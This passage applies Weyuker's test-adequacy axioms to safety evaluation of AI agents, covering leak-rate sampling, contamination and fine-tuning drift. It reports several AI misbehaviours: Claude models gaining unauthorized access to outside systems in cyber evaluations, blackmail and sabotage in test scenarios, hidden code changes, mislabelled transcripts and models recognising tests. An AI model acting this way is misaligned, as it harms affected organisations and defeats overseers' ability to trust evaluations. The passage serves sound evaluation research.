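A company may keep testing after it has met its criterion. Under Weyuker's third axiom, monotonicity, the extra tests cannot make the testing inadequate. If T is adequate for P, so is every test set that contains T. Weyuker reasoned that a criterion sets a minimum, and a test set that meets it will still meet it with more tests. But the axiom conflicts with a requirement that seems just as natural, that a system must pass its tests before anyone calls the testing adequate.

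### The theorem

Weyuker called that requirement the correctness condition. If P(t) is the program's output on input t and S(t) is the required output, the condition is that P(t) = S(t) for every t in T. Her theorem states that if a criterion is monotonic and includes the correctness condition, any program with an adequate test set is correct. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that T is adequate for P, but P gives the wrong output on some input t.
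2. By monotonicity, T with t added is also adequate for P.
3. By the correctness condition, P gives the right output on everything in that larger set, including t, which contradicts step 1.

It follows that no incorrect program has an adequate test set, so the criterion violates applicability too.

The mistyped message program shows the conflict. It passes the two tests that cover both of its branches, so branch coverage with the correctness condition accepts this test set. If the tester adds a test with an unapproved message to an outsider, the program fails that test. The criterion then rejects the larger set, although that set still covers both branches and also reveals the fault.

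Weyuker found the same conflict in a published criterion, mutation adequacy, which requires the tests to distinguish a program from copies with small planted changes. As originally defined, it applied only to programs that passed all their tests, so it satisfied neither monotonicity nor applicability. That restriction did not help distinguish the copies from the program, and without it the criterion satisfies both axioms.

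### Two ways out

Weyuker kept monotonicity and dropped the correctness condition. She pointed out that people sometimes release programs with known minor errors, so such a program should be able to count as adequately tested. She expected the correctness condition to hold usually anyway, because testers don't normally apply a criterion until they think they have finished. If a later test reveals an error, the developers repair the program and test it again before certifying it.

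Parrish and Zweben (1993), in *Clarifying some fundamental concepts in software testing*, looked for properties that suit "realistic models of testing". According to Zhu and colleagues, Parrish and Zweben kept the correctness condition and limited monotonicity to test sets that the program passes. Under this limited version, T′ is adequate if it contains an adequate set T and P passes every test in T′. Step 2 of the proof no longer works, because P does not pass every test in the set once t is added.

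This version fits how testers decide when to stop. Someone who has just found an error has reason to expect more, and Weyuker granted that testing should ideally continue as long as errors turn up. But some programs still have no adequate test set. If line 4 of the message program read `send := not approved`, the program would mishandle every message to an outsider, so no test set could both cover that branch and pass. One could refuse to call such a program adequately tested until someone repairs it, but then "inadequate" could mean either that there were too few tests or that the program is broken. Weyuker wanted applicability so that testers could tell what had gone wrong.

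### A failure late in testing

Suppose the company with the office agent plans 29,956 runs, enough to rule out a leak rate of 0.01%, and the agent leaks a customer list in run 29,000. Under the correctness condition, the testing is now inadequate, and more runs cannot help because the leak stays in the test set. Unless the company changes the agent, it can restore adequacy only by deleting the run. Under Weyuker's version, the company completes the plan and reports that the testing was adequate and the agent failed. That report is more useful because it directs attention to the agent.

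The claim that the agent never leaks is now false, but the runs still give a 95% upper bound on its leak rate of about 0.016%, based on one leak in 29,956 runs. Ruling out 0.01% after one leak would take about 47,400 runs in total, but the company shouldn't simply add the missing 17,500 after seeing the leak. An agent that leaks in exactly 0.01% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the original plan, but a 7.6% chance if the company adds those runs whenever it has seen exactly one leak. The extra runs don't make the testing less adequate, but the rule for adding them has to be in the plan from the start.

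The correctness condition also makes adequacy depend on the grader. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, call a grader complete if it passes every correct result and sound if every result it passes is correct. They observe that graders are rarely sound in practice. A grader that passed everything would allow any agent to meet the correctness condition. With a grader that raised one false alarm per 10,000 runs, even an agent that never leaked would have a 95% chance of having at least one of 29,956 runs flagged and so violating the condition.

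Weyuker observed that developers release software with known failures, and AI developers do the same with models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company has deliberately left certain issues, such as whistleblowing, unaddressed because it has not analysed their causes well enough for a principled fix. If a test set includes a case that triggers such a failure, the correctness condition makes the set inadequate, however thorough it is.

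One advantage of Parrish and Zweben's position is that it treats a failure as a reason to keep testing. A criterion could do the same by requiring, say, ten variants of every scenario the agent fails. But then adding a failing test without its variants would make an adequate set inadequate, so the criterion would not be monotonic. It is simpler to attach the follow-up tests to a new claim. If the company repairs the agent, it has a new system to test. If it wants to release the agent unrepaired, it needs a weaker claim, such as a limit on the leak rate in email tasks, and that claim has its own test requirements.

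In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, so the more complete search showed a worse record for the models.

### Pass rates and proportions

Some rules only appear to violate monotonicity. Suppose a company requires a pass rate of 95%. An agent that passes 19 of 20 tests meets this rule, but if it then fails a 21st test, its pass rate falls to 90.5% and it no longer does. However, the pass rate measures the agent's performance, not the adequacy of the tests, and the 21 tests still examine everything that the 20 did.

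A rule that at least half of the scenarios must look like real work is different, because it sets a condition on the tests themselves. A set of six scenarios with three realistic ones meets it. Adding a seventh that looks like a test lowers the share to 43%, which makes the set inadequate and so truly violates monotonicity.

The same could happen with real test suites. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), participants rated the plausibility of 100 alignment scenarios, and the average was 3.86. The paper attributes this moderate score to adversarial probes, such as jailbreak attempts, which it describes as essential even though they don't represent typical use. If a standard required an average of 3.8, adding ten more probes rated 3.0 each would lower the average to 3.78, so making the suite more thorough would make it fail the standard.

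Rules that require a certain proportion of realistic scenarios usually exist to stop artificial scenarios from dominating the average result. Weighting the results achieves this without giving testers a reason to reject useful tests. The criterion can then require a number of realistic scenarios instead of a proportion, for example at least six scenarios, of which at least three look like real work. A set of tests that meets this requirement still meets it when testers add more. A claim about failure rates needs a random sample of real tasks, and testers should mark which tests belong to the sample before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever part of a large pool looks best.

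### When tests affect later models

Running an ordinary program doesn't change it. AI developers, however, may train a later model on data that contains the tests, or train the model to correct the failures the tests revealed. Either can make the old tests less informative.

The first problem is benchmark contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so developers struggle to keep them out of new training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment with small language models trained on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more.

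Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four choices, and the right one depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained pairs of adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, and gave each adapter in a pair the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task could be tried with one adapter that had seen its fact and one that had not. Without the fact, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure to the fact raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

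Exposure still raised scores by 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.80 to 5.60 points when the data structure or programming interface changed as well. But exposure does not guarantee a high score. Although each fact appeared 64 times in training, even the best exposed adapters chose correctly only 36% of the time.

For safety tests, the evidence is clearer on the second problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour in fictional scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in new scenarios that closely resembled the tests lowered the rate to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

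However, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They got the same improvement on the tests from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The model trained on these conversations also did better on an automated alignment assessment. A fall from 22% to 1% can therefore mean that the model has improved broadly or has only learned to handle this kind of scenario, and the original tests cannot show which.

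### Monotonicity fails only if the system stays the same

Neither problem violates monotonicity, because the axiom compares test sets for the same P, and a retrained model is a different P. The old tests remain adequate for the old model, but the developer must reassess whether they are adequate for the new one.

A criterion that considers only scenario types would wrongly accept the old tests for an agent trained on them, because they still cover all twelve types of office scenario. The criterion must also consider which tests influenced the system. Let E(P) be the tests that influenced the development of P, and suppose that the criterion counts only the part of T outside E(P). If the original criterion was monotonic, so is the amended one, because adding tests to T never shrinks that part. But E(P) can grow from one model to the next, so a fixed test set may gradually become inadequate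 and need replacing. After large improvements on the original blackmail tests, researchers at Anthropic moved to new simulated settings and found four further kinds of failure, including hidden code changes and mislabelled transcripts.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a similar approach to producing evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI. The pipeline starts with a baseline evaluation but leaves the results out of the final grade, since contamination could inflate them. It then uses altered questions and newly generated scenarios.

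Deciding what belongs in E(P) is difficult. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination:

- Direct: the training data contain the test item, possibly reworded.
- Derivative: they contain the source from which someone wrote the item.
- Temporal: they contain the outcome that the item asks the model to predict.
- Distributional: they contain so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
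- Acquired: the model obtains the answer during the test, for example by finding it online.

Keeping the test set private prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination can differ from run to run, so testers have to check the transcripts and exclude the affected runs. In an audit of 41 documents, Angulo and colleagues found none that addressed all five kinds of contamination. Agreement between the two coders was low, so the audit's finer distinctions are less reliable. If a developer does not disclose a model's training data, "unknown" may be the only honest entry, and an outside evaluator should then write new tests instead of assuming that E(P) is empty.

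Tests can also influence a system without entering its training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when developers keep choosing methods that do well on a benchmark, the effect is like repeatedly using the same validation data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how repeated queries to one held-out test set can pass information to a model through the evaluator.

Selection can mislead even when every test is new. Suppose a developer tries 20 fixes on an agent that leaks in 1% of runs, none of the fixes works, and each version gets 299 fresh runs. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no leaks, so the chance that at least one looks successful is 64%. 299 runs are enough to test a single version, but not to choose the best of 20. If the developer picks one version and tests it again on 299 fresh scenarios, the chance of seeing no leaks is again 5%.

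Anthropic describes a similar separation. When an audit reveals a problem, developers recreate it in a small fixed evaluation and use that to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a different distribution and do not train or tune against the audits. The company also excludes public test sets from training with the help of canary strings, distinctive markers that make test data easy to filter out.

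An agent that keeps notes between runs is a harder case because it changes during testing. The hundredth run tests a different system from the first, and the order of the tests matters. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, includes this kind of change among the obstacles to measuring AI, since reliability normally means that an unchanged system gives consistent results. The axiom applies if testers clear the notes before every run. If the agent will keep its notes in real use, each test should be a series of tasks, and every series should start from the same state.

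### Adequacy as a degree

A yes-or-no criterion cannot express how much an extra test contributes. Zhu and Hall (1993), in *Test data adequacy measurement*, therefore treated adequacy as a degree. For a fixed program and specification, let C(T) be the score of test set T, from 0 to 1. Their five axioms, as Zhu and colleagues list them, are:

1. Empty set: the empty test set scores 0.
2. Exhaustive testing: the test set with every input scores 1.
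3. Monotonicity: if A is a subset of B, then C(A) ≤ C(B).
4. Convergence: the scores of a growing series of test sets approach the score of all of them combined.
5. Diminishing returns: if A is a subset of B, then for every test set T, C(A ∪ T) – C(A) ≥ C(B ∪ T) – C(B).

The first four axioms apply to AI systems, but the second and fourth have to allow for an unlimited number of repeated runs. The same input can produce different outputs, so running every input once is not exhaustive.

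Under the fifth property, a batch of tests T adds at least as much to the score of a small test set A as to the score of a larger set B that contains A. If A is empty, this becomes C(B ∪ T) ≤ C(B) + C(T), so two test sets together never score more than the sum of their separate scores.

Coverage measures have this property whenever one test is enough to meet any given obligation. Under the pair criterion, an email test that contains a conflict and looks like real work adds 3/16 to the coverage of an empty test set, but adds nothing to the six tests that already cover every pair. Sample size works the same way if the score is the chance of detecting a leak rate of 1%. The first 100 runs raise that chance from 0 to 63%, the next 100 add 23 percentage points, and the 100 after that add 8.5.

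Variants of the same scenarios lose value faster. After Kaur's correction for overlap, the 300 runs of twelve office scenarios counted as about 88. At the same correlation, doubling the total to 600 gives 102, doubling it again gives 110, and no number of variants gives more than 120. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a worse case, an Anthropic test suite made up of many similar variants of three core scenarios. In all three, the model often wrote that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the suite to represent real behaviour.

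### Paired tests have increasing returns

Diminishing returns fail when tests are informative only in combination. To see whether the office agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluator needs two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work. Pairing each of the three tools with and without a goal conflict gives six cells. Suppose a cell counts only when the evaluator has run both versions.

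| Tests run for one cell | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Test-like version only | 0 |
| Work-like version only | 0 |
| Both | 1/6 |

The work-like version adds 0 to the score of an empty test set but 1/6 to the score of a set that already contains the test-like version. This violates the fifth axiom, which would require 0 ≥ 1/6. The other axioms still hold, since extra tests never lower the score and all twelve types together score 1.

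This affects how evaluators plan their tests. The six tests that scored 16 of 16 on the pair criterion score 0 of 6 here, because no two of them share a cell. Six tests that completed three cells would score 3 of 6. Whichever test is run first adds nothing to the score, so an evaluator who stopped when the next test would add nothing would run no tests at all.

Treating each pair as a single test restores diminishing returns for the office agent, since every pair then adds 1/6 no matter when it is run. But the axiom has a deeper weakness: it depends on the scale used for the scores. Under the tool criterion, tests of one, two and three tools score 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so each new tool adds the same amount. Squaring the scores gives 1/9, 4/9 and 1. Every test set keeps its rank, but the gains now grow from 1/9 to 3/9 to 5/9, which violates the axiom. It is therefore useful to know whether a particular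 criterion has diminishing returns, but this shouldn't be required of every criterion.

### Axioms for AI test scores

Zhu and Hall based their axioms on measurement theory, the study of which numbers can represent a comparison such as "this test set is at least as adequate as that one". Perrier outlines a proposal to take the same approach for AI, with "is at least as capable as" as an example of the comparison. The proposal concerns measurements of AI systems, not whether a test set was sufficient.

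*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) gives axioms for a score that measures an agent's autonomy and general intelligence on a collection of tasks, called a battery. One axiom, "restricted monotonicity", requires that an agent's score not fall if its results improve, its performance across groups of tasks becomes no more uneven, and its costs do not rise. This is unrelated to Parrish and Zweben's version. The other three axioms require the score to be unaffected by relabelling, to respond most strongly near the pass mark of each task, and to treat groups of tasks symmetrically while penalising uneven performance.

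| Source | What gets the score | What monotonicity compares |
|---|---|---|
| Weyuker | a test set, yes or no | a test set and a larger one |
| Parrish and Zweben | a test set, yes or no | a test set and a larger one that the program passes |
| Zhu and Hall | a test set, from 0 to 1 | a test set and a larger one |
| Chojecki | an agent | worse and better results on the same battery |

Chojecki's score is a verdict on the agent, so it may well fall when someone adds tasks that the agent does badly. But its penalty for unevenness would suit safety evaluations poorly. If an agent stopped leaking data by email but kept leaking it through the file share, a heavy enough penalty could lower its score even though its conduct had improved.

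Chojecki also proves a result that comes closer to an adequacy criterion. If scores change only gradually between similar batteries, and every possible battery is close to one in a finite panel, then strong results on the panel guarantee nearly as good a result on every possible battery. A panel that meets this second condition still meets it after another battery is added, so the rule is monotonic in Weyuker's sense. The difficulty is the assumption of gradual change. Angell and colleagues saw a request's harm rate change enormously when it was reworded. That experiment compared wordings, not whole batteries, but it suggests that evaluators would need evidence of gradual change before relying on such a guarantee for safety.

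## Whether two models that behave alike need the same tests: antiextensionality

Unlike monotonicity, which compares two test sets for one system, antiextensionality (Weyuker's fifth axiom) is about whether a test set that is adequate for one system is also adequate for another. It implies that two systems can behave identically and still need different tests, which sounds odd if testing is a check on behaviour.

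### What the axiom requires

Programs P and Q are equivalent, written P ≡ Q, if they give the same output on every input. The antiextensionality axiom requires that, for some equivalent programs P and Q, there is a test set T that is adequate for P but not for Q.

Antiextensionality requires only one pair of equivalent programs for which a test set is adequate for one but not the other. Most equivalent programs may still need the same tests. Weyuker noted that a stronger axiom, under which no two equivalent programs share an adequate test set, would contradict monotonicity. If one test set is adequate for P and another is adequate for an equivalent program Q, then by monotonicity the two sets combined are adequate for both.

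Her argument was that a program-based criterion depends on the implementation, and two implementations can compute the same function in different ways. She illustrated it with mutation adequacy, under which the tests must expose small planted changes. The following program, P, finds the position of the first largest number in a list A of N numbers:

```
1  R := 1
2  I := 2
3  while I ≤ N do
4      if A(I) > A(R) then R := I
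5      I := I + 1
6  output R
```

Program Q is the same as P except that line 2 sets I to 1. Q therefore begins by comparing the first number with itself, which changes nothing, so P ≡ Q. Now suppose someone introduces the same fault in both programs by changing line 1 to `R := 2`.

| List | Correct output | P with the fault | Q with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 3 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
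| 3 1 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| 1 2 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 2 1 | 1 | **2** | **2** |

The first four lists form a test set that is mutation adequate for P, according to a 1978 argument that Weyuker cites. They expose the planted fault in P because the loop never checks the first number. In Q the loop checks it, which corrects the wrong start unless the first two numbers tie for the largest. None of the four lists has such a tie, so they miss the fault in Q and are not mutation adequate for it. Adding the fifth list would expose the fault.

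The axiom only requires that some pair exists, so a useless criterion can satisfy it. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland describe one called "Gödel adequacy", which assigns every program a unique number and accepts any test set that contains that number. Equivalent programs have different numbers, so the criterion is antiextensional, but it has nothing to do with finding errors. Zhu and colleagues list a renaming property among three that Weyuker added in 1988. It requires that changing the names of a program's variables does not change which test sets are adequate. This rules out Gödel adequacy, but not a variant that standardises the names before numbering the programs.

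In *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, Zweben and Gourlay (1989) raised related doubts about whether the properties were fundamental or precise enough, and Weyuker defended them. In *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, Parrish and Zweben (1991) found that several of the eleven properties depended on one another, largely because of "five very weak existential properties". They modified three properties and produced a stronger set of seven.

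### Criteria that ignore the program

Parrish and Zweben also defined program-independent criteria, which, as Zhu and colleagues explain, measure adequacy without regard to the program. Such a criterion, for example "run this fixed benchmark", must violate antiextensionality because C(P, S, T) has the same value for every P. A test set that is adequate for one program is therefore adequate for every program, including equivalent ones. The tool, pair and full criteria for the office agent are also program-independent if they count only the scenarios in the test plan.

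Antiextensionality also rules out a larger class of criteria, the *extensional* ones, which give the same answer for any two equivalent systems. Suppose the company counts an email scenario only if the run reaches the decision whether to send. An agent whose mail tool keeps crashing then needs more runs than one whose tool works, so the criterion is not program-independent. But it is still extensional because, apart from chance differences between runs, it gives the same answer for any two agents that behave identically.

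A criterion can satisfy the axiom without examining a model's internals if it depends on the model's history. The contamination rule described earlier does this by excluding tests that influenced a system's development. If two agents behave identically but only one was trained on the twelve office scenarios, those scenarios could be adequate for testing the other agent but not the one trained on them.

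### Three ways for two models to be alike

Suppose two suppliers offer the company office agents, A and B, and each agent completes 299 independent runs without a leak. The company has planned further tests of both. After A passes its share, B's supplier argues that B can skip them because the two agents behave identically. That could mean any of three things:

| Relation | What it means for A and B | How the company could know |
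|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour on the tests run | Neither leaked in 299 runs | By running the tests |
| Same behaviour on every possible input | Both give the same replies and take the same actions, with the same probabilities, whatever anyone sends them | By trying every input, or from how the agents were built |
| Same internals | Both have the same weights, or use the same method to reach their answers | By comparing weights or studying activations |

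The supplier has evidence for the first relation, but the argument depends on the second. In most disputes about whether similar models need separate tests, people confuse the two. If B leaks in 0.5% of runs and A never does, B still has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a leak. The company can reject the argument without a theory about B's internals, because the agents may differ on untested inputs.

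Some networks satisfy the second relation but not the third. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so a single picture shows a network's behaviour on every input. One network, found by an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. The researchers trained another to draw the same skull using stochastic gradient descent, the conventional method. The outputs match, but the neurons build up the picture in radically different ways. Kumar and colleagues note that nobody could display a language model's whole behaviour this way.

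The third relation depends on the level of detail at which the models are compared. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that structurally similar networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, learned different algorithms, which the paper named Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later found that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm despite low-level differences. A criterion that compares neurons might therefore require different tests for the two kinds, while one that compares abstract algorithms would not.

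Comparing raw weights is too strict. If someone reorders the neurons in a layer and moves their connections with them, the list of weights changes but the outputs don't, apart from rounding error. Reordering neurons is like renaming variables in a program, and a sensible criterion should ignore both.

### The case for the axiom

The argument that antiextensionality should hold for AI models has two premises and a conclusion:

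1. Testers never observe that two models agree on every input.
2. A model's internals affect which untested inputs are risky.
3. Therefore, the tests a model needs depend on its internals.

The first premise is true of language models, which have far too many inputs to try. People can sometimes know that two networks are equivalent because of how they built them. Kumar and colleagues, for example, rebuilt their evolved network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. But two suppliers who train their models separately have no such guarantee that the models are equivalent.

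Ordinary software provides some evidence for the second premise. Staats and colleagues observed that a program's structure affects the effectiveness of MC/DC, a coverage criterion based on the conditions in a program's decisions. For neural networks, Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured" internals, in which separate mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts. They compare this to code with slightly different copies of the same logic pasted into many files. If language models are like this, good behaviour in one context is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. However, each network they examined draws only a single picture, and the idea remains a hypothesis for large models.

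The office agents show how the premises combine. Suppose agent A uses one mechanism to check for permission, whichever tool it uses. Agent B has a separate mechanism for each tool, and each mechanism has an independent 10% chance of being faulty. For simplicity, assume a faulty mechanism always leaks. The company tests both agents on email and sees no leak. For A, this also rules out leaks through the file share and the web form. B still has a 19% chance of leaking through at least one of those two tools. If the company accepts a risk of at most 5%, the email tests are adequate for A but not for B.

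Now suppose that none of B's mechanisms is faulty, and that A and B give the same response to every input. The two models are then equivalent but need different tests, as the axiom requires.

But a company can draw this conclusion only if it knows about the agents' mechanisms. If it sees only their behaviour, it gets the same results from both and has no reason to test one more than the other. Testing both on every tool would waste effort on A, but testing both only on email could miss failures in B.

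### Identical models do identical harm

An obvious objection to antiextensionality is that two models that behave identically on every input leak in the same situations and cause the same harm, so it seems arbitrary for a regulator to demand more tests of one than of the other. The objection also applies to models that word their emails differently but leak in the same situations.

A defender of the axiom can reply that adequacy is about the evidence needed, not the harm done. This reply works for agents A and B, because the company doesn't know that neither does any harm. The 19% measures what the company doesn't know about B.

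However, the reply works only if the company doesn't know that A and B behave identically. If it learned this, the email tests of A would clear B as well, and the 19% would drop to zero. The difference in testing needs would disappear, although B's internals would not have changed.

Weyuker's two list programs are a harder case for the defender. P and Q are obviously equivalent, yet mutation adequacy still requires an extra test for Q. Someone who knows they are equivalent learns no more from running that test on Q than from running it on P. Her position on programs that have been proved correct suggests that adequacy measures how well someone has tested the program, whatever else they know about it. This answer is consistent, but a safety decision should use everything the evaluator knows. An evaluator with a sound proof of equivalence can reasonably rely on it, while reporting that B's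 own tests were inadequate by the criterion.

### A lookup table and a reasoning model

A table that stored a reply to every possible input would behave the same as a model that worked out those replies by reasoning. No one could build such a table for a language model, but clock-face addition has only 12 × 12 = 144 possible pairs of inputs, so a table for it is easy to make. A correct table and a correct adding program are equivalent because they give the same answer for every pair.

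Weyuker wrote that a test set should in some sense represent the whole domain. If one entry in the table is wrong, 20 sums chosen at random have only a 14% chance of including it, and the other entries provide no information about it. An adding program is more likely to fail systematically. If it fails to wrap around and returns 14 for 8 + 6, it gets 66 of the 144 sums wrong, and the chance that all 20 tests miss the fault is less than one in 200,000. Twenty tests can therefore represent the adding program's whole domain, at least for faults of this kind, but the table needs an exhaustive test.

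This is the best argument for the axiom, because the difference between the two systems is large and easy to explain. A tester who sees only outputs can't tell a table from an adding program. If they always planned for the table, they would always need exhaustive testing, which Weyuker's second axiom rules out. All behavioural testing therefore has to assume that the system treats similar inputs in similar ways. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark breaks this assumption for those questions, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it handles others.

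### Two equivalent models after the same fine-tuning

Two models that behave identically can behave differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x for an input x. Model P has a = 0 and b = 0, while model Q has a = 1 and b = 0, so both output 0 for every x.

If we now train both models to output 1 when x = 1, by gradient descent on half the squared error, the gradient is (ab – 1)b for a and (ab – 1)a for b. In P both gradients are 0, so training never changes P. In Q the gradient for b is –1, so a step of size 0.1 raises b to 0.1, and Q now outputs 0.1x. Further steps bring its output closer to x.

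Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They also trained a third model to imitate the oracle in the same way, starting from random weights. They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates.

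The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned it at about the same speed. The same was true of multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic. The experiment shows only that the models agreed very closely on the kinds of text used, not on every input. But the two-weight network shows that even perfect agreement would not have guaranteed the same result from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is an intervention, and *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general pattern that two internal representations can be equivalent under observation and still disagree under intervention.

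The specification determines whether the original models need different tests. If the company runs its agent with fixed weights, and the safety claim covers only that agent, it doesn't matter how the agent would respond to training it will never receive. If a supplier publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the agent, the claim should also cover the versions customers can make. The training data are then part of the input, and the two models are no longer equivalent because they respond differently to the same data.

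Testers can check such a claim without reading the weights. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model in several ways and judged it by the strongest unwanted ability that any fine-tuning run restored. This tests the behaviour of a larger system that includes the fine-tuning. The case is therefore consistent with extensional criteria, as long as "every possible input" includes everything that users can do to the model.

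### What to require of each kind of criterion

Behavioural criteria should not have to satisfy antiextensionality. A fixed benchmark violates the axiom because it gives every model the same tests, but this makes results comparable and lets evaluators write the tests before a model exists. A company that knows nothing about the internals of agents A and B should test both on all three tools. If it learns something about their history, it can adjust the tests. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a tester who knew which model started from random weights could have told which one was likely to relearn Korean quickly. Without such information, there is no good reason for a behavioural criterion to treat two equivalent models differently. This limit matters most when a model can recognise tests.

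Criteria based on a model's internals, such as its activations, should satisfy the antiextensionality axiom. If such a criterion never separated equivalent models, reading the internals could at best be an easier way to learn about behaviour. But the axiom alone is too weak, because a rule that required extra tests whenever the checksum of a model's weight file was odd would satisfy it. Two further conditions would exclude such rules. Reordering a model's neurons should not change which tests it needs, and the criterion should require different tests for two equivalent models only if there is evidence that they are likely to fail in different places.

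That evidence can be wrong. If the company wrongly concludes that an agent has a separate mechanism for each tool, it runs some unnecessary tests. The more serious mistake is to conclude wrongly that one mechanism covers all three tools, because the company may then miss a leak. Evaluators should therefore require stronger evidence about a model's internals to drop a test than to add one.

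## Updated models, components and whole systems: when earlier tests still count

Tested systems rarely stay the same. The company with the office agent may move to a newer model, reword the system prompt or add a calendar tool, and each change makes a new P. The company can then reuse the test set by running the same scenarios on the new agent, or reuse the earlier results without running any tests. Weyuker's last three axioms are about whether the test set T is adequate for a different program. Reusing results requires the stronger assumption that the new system would behave as the old one did.

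### Programs of the same shape

Two programs have the same shape if changing constants, relational operators such as < and =, and arithmetic operators can turn one into the other. The general multiple change axiom requires that some pair of programs with the same shape need different tests. The following pair is adapted from Weyuker:

```
P: if x < 2 then output 1 else output 4
Q: if x = 100 then output 1 else output 4
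```

The test set {0, 1, 2, 4} covers both branches of P but only one branch of Q, because none of the inputs is 100.

A neural network's weights are constants in a program whose structure is the architecture. By this definition, any two models with the same architecture have the same shape, even if one is a finished product and the other has random weights. So a shared shape is almost no reason to think that old tests are enough. A fixed benchmark that serves as the whole criterion violates this axiom for the same reason it violates antiextensionality.

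Weyuker also considered programs that are close in both form and behaviour. She called two programs "very close" if they have the same shape and give the same output on every input, and "almost the same" if they also differ by only a single change. The *equivalent multiple change property* requires very close programs to have the same adequate test sets. The *equivalent single change property* requires this only of programs that are almost the same. She made both properties optional because she wasn't sure that her definitions captured closeness properly.

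Path coverage and mutation adequacy violate both properties. The earlier path programs and list programs show this, because the two programs in each pair differ in only one constant. Only one of the five criteria Weyuker examined has both properties. It requires the tests to distinguish a program from nearly every other program of the same size or smaller.

### What "close" means for a model

A fine-tuned model is not very close to the original in this sense, because the developer trained it to change some outputs. Compression, which stores the weights less precisely, changes many weights slightly. A new system prompt changes no weights but changes what the model reads before every task. In all three cases, the useful question is how much the behaviour changed.

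*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of drift between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. Testers estimate D as the share of requests in a fixed set whose outcome type changes. D misses changes within a type, as *RADE* acknowledges. If both versions of the office agent reply to a supplier but the new one attaches the customer list, D doesn't count this change.

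Chance can make an unchanged system appear to drift. An agent that asks for approval in 90% of runs of some scenario will act differently in 18% of pairs of runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore begins with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. On questions about self-interest, the samples typically differed by about three percentage points. Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, without which a report of "no drift" means little. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this minimum was about 3 points for a model that nearly always answered well, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers. Halving this minimum takes four times as many questions.

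Measuring closeness doesn't save the company any testing. Suppose the old office agent completed 299 scenarios without a leak, and the company wants to show that the new one behaves the same way. If it runs the new agent on those scenarios and sees no leaks, those runs alone rule out a leak rate above 1%, without the old agent's results. The comparison is more useful when the versions differ, because it shows which requests need inspection.

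### How far small updates move safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, such as mathematics and code, and measured average refusal rates on seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than the originals. Mathematics data lowered the rate by at most 5.6 points. Code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so the type of data does not reliably predict the change, and neither does the size of the update.

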